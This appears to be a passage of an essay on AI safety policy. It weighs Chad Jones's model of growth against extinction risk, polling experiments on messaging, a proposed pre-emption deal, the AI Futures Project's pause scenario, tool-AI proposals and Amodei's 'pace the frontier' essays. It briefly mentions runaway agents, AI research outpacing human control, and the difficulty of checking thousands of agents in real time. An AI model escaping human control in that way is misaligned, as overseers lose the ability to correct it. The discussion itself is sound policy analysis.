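Safety and growth can also conflict for a whole society that has no rivals. In a simple model from a 2024 paper by the economist Chad Jones, AI makes everyone's income grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Society decides how many years to run the AI before switching it off for good, and keeps the income gained by then.

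Someone who cares only about average income would never switch off an AI that raised income by 10% a year but carried a 1% annual risk of human extinction. After a century, average income would be about 8,000 times today's, counting extinction as zero, but there would be a 63% chance that nobody was left. An advocate who defends safety only because it helps growth has no grounds to object to that choice.

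Jones instead assumes that people want to maximise

(chance of survival) × (satisfaction with life at the income reached)

People should run the AI for another year as long as they value a year of life at less than ten years of spending, since ten is the growth rate divided by the risk. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about six years of spending. That value rises as people get richer, so at some point they should stop. How soon depends on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to them.

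| Satisfaction from each doubling of income | Years of AI | Income when society stops | Total risk of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same every time | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Half as much as the last doubling | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| A quarter as much as the last doubling | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

People in the first row would accept a gamble with a more than one-in-six chance of human extinction, while people in the second would give up enormous wealth to avoid it. Both are reasonable descriptions of what people want. Economists haven't settled which is closer to the truth, though many studies of attitudes to financial risk support the lower rows.

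The answer also depends heavily on the yearly risk. At 2% a year, the growth rate is five times the risk, which is less than six, so nobody in the table would start. At 0.5%, people in the first row would run the AI for 140 years and accept a total risk of 50%, and those in the second row would run it for 11 years and accept about 5%. Halving the yearly risk therefore makes society richer but doesn't lower the total risk, because people use the extra safety to get more growth. This supports the claim that safety enables abundance, but it would disappoint anyone who wanted safety for its own sake.

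In this model, slowing down doesn't help by itself. If society halves both the growth rate and the yearly risk, it reaches the same income at the same total risk, only later. A delay is useful only if people use the time to make each step less dangerous.

Medical gains can change the result more than financial ones. Suppose AI would let someone with 40 years left live another 80 instead. If that person ignored everyone else, a 50% chance of immediate death would be a fair gamble. But most safety advocates also count future generations, who would never be born if humanity went extinct and would gain nothing from their ancestors' longer lives.

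### Which messages move people

Advocates who avoid talking about extinction could reply that the subject doesn't persuade anyone. Some experimental evidence supports this. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, published a randomised trial that measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different harms from AI. Environmental harm was the most effective subject. On an index that set its score at 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction came last with 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

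The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the opposite worry, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants headlines about AI catastrophe, immediate harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms.

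Plain talk about extinction seems to do little damage to other causes but also to recruit few people. Neither study compared presenting a safety rule as protection from disaster with presenting the same rule as a way to growth, which is the comparison that would help most here. The British results favour local and familiar harms over extinction, but they don't show that a promise of abundance would do better.

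### Leicht's defence and the pre-emption bargain

Anton Leicht doubts that a mass movement would help. He expects such a movement to adopt crude or misguided proposals and make serious safety organisations look like cranks. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and Transformer reports that the man arrested for it had posted on PauseAI's public forum. PauseAI condemned the attack.

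Leicht is also sceptical of joining a broad alliance of people worried about jobs, children and data centres. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, written in autumn 2025, he argues that such an alliance would treat frontier safety as an extra. If safety advocates added a testing requirement to a popular child-safety bill, industry lobbyists could ask for only that clause to be removed, and the advocates' allies would have little reason to fight for it.

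Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will act on AI one way or another, and that the safety community's concerns "will be left out" if it avoids politics. Leicht proposes a deal with the accelerationists, who also take powerful AI seriously. Congress would pass a narrow but strong federal law on frontier safety and, in exchange, block a wider range of state AI laws.

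Shortly before, Dean Ball, a policy writer who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, had proposed a version of this deal that offered roughly SB 53 as a federal law. Leicht thought advocates would need more, such as light testing before release. A reader of Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, also called the offer unbalanced, since AI companies weren't going to leave California to escape SB 53. The reader wanted a testing institute with as much money as Britain's. A reply that appears to be from Ball said he would happily fund one, though not in the same bill, and that almost no accelerationist would object. A year later the American institute still had $10 million.

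A deal like this concedes less than arguing that safety enables growth. Advocates only have to give accelerationists something they want, without persuading them that safety is good for growth. In *A Coalition For The Future*, Leicht reports that few people he met at a Berkeley conference attended by both camps would have refused the deal if they could simply enact it, but neither side trusted the other to keep to it.

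Runaway agents and a resignation post made frontier safety a public issue in 2026, though Leicht had seen no obvious way for that to happen. He also warned that the politics would get harder after the midterm elections. Democrats now have less reason to give up state laws, and Amodei opposes broad pre-emption too. No federal law has passed, so the advocates who waited have not yet gained anything from the public attention.

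### A pause as the way to growth

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 scenario published by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree to pause frontier AI for a couple of years, check each other's compliance and then continue slowly, and the economy still grows faster than ever before. "We’re not exactly de-growthers," Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who runs the project, told Semafor. Semafor's reporter noted that existing models could support years of growth while companies learn to use them.

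Plan A still demands a pause, and it promises abundance if the pause works. Kokotajlo and his colleagues say openly that they want the pause because they think unchecked AI could kill everyone.

Under Jones's assumptions, a two-year pause that lowered growth from 10% to 2% would leave everyone's income about 15% lower than otherwise at every later date. Even people in the first row of the table should accept such a pause if it cut the risk of extinction by three percentage points, and people in the lower rows would accept it for a smaller reduction. This calculation leaves out anyone who would die waiting for a cure. Kokotajlo's group thinks the pause would reduce the risk by far more than three points.

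The harder objection is political. Semafor's reporter compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders put aside self-interest. Lifland, who also works at the AI Futures Project, expects a safe transition to take many years, much longer than the American lead, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would join the race too, resuming development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

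### Tools instead of agents

Tegmark offers another way to have both caution and abundance. If governments required AI companies to prove their products safe, as drug companies must, he expects the market to produce powerful but controllable tools that do science, cure diseases and raise productivity. Superintelligence would have to wait until someone could prove it safe, which may never happen.

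His colleague Anthony Aguirre counts an AI system as a tool unless it is highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent all at once. He worries about systems that combine all three traits and would allow the others. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is better at its job than any person, but it does nothing else and pursues no plans of its own. A self-driving car acts on its own but can't write a computer virus.

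This approach would protect much of the abundance people hope for in medicine. It would lose more in office work, where the gain comes from letting an agent work unsupervised. In the refund example, paying a clerk to check each request would use up a quarter of what a correct one earns. Companies would keep asking for more autonomy, and a chatbot becomes an agent once somebody connects it to a browser and a bank account. Regulators would therefore have to watch how people use a model as well as how developers build it. A tool can also help a person make a pathogen, so the approach deals with loss of control better than with misuse.

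### Pace instead of pause

*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that employees of AI companies signed in July 2026, also tries to combine caution with abundance. It begins with AI's potential to "create a dramatically better future", then warns that AI research done by AI could move too fast for humans to control. Zvi writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed the letter.

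The signers want an international effort to build the means of slowing down, but they didn't ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the many signers he had spoken to "don’t want a pause". The word "pace" gained so many supporters partly because it can mean almost any speed. Dean Ball, one of the signers, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today’s rate", as quoted in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. By contrast, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* connects the word with Plan A, which starts with a pause.

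Amodei adopted the word in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) opens with the diseases AI might cure, and with his father, who died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Amodei then argues that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) reports that Amodei considers the 2023 pause letter premature, because studying the alignment of that period's models was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei now thinks that even an extra year or two, used for alignment, could greatly reduce the risk.

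He admits that caution will slow progress somewhat, so the essay concedes less than most arguments that safety enables progress. The doubts are about whether companies will accept the delay. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reported for Axios that investors expect a return on more than $7 trillion of AI spending over five years, and that customers can move to cheaper open models. Companies run thousands of agents at once, which makes it very difficult to check them in real time. Some evaluators also share funders with the companies they check. Kokotajlo told her he doesn't believe AI can be scaled safely at all. An architect at the software company Palantir disagreed and said people can work out how.

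In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei says that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe choice is to stop the car. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations of models to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days total 12 weeks, less than a quarter of the shorter delay that Amodei himself said would greatly reduce the risk. Amodei describes the waiting period as an experiment and "a first small step".
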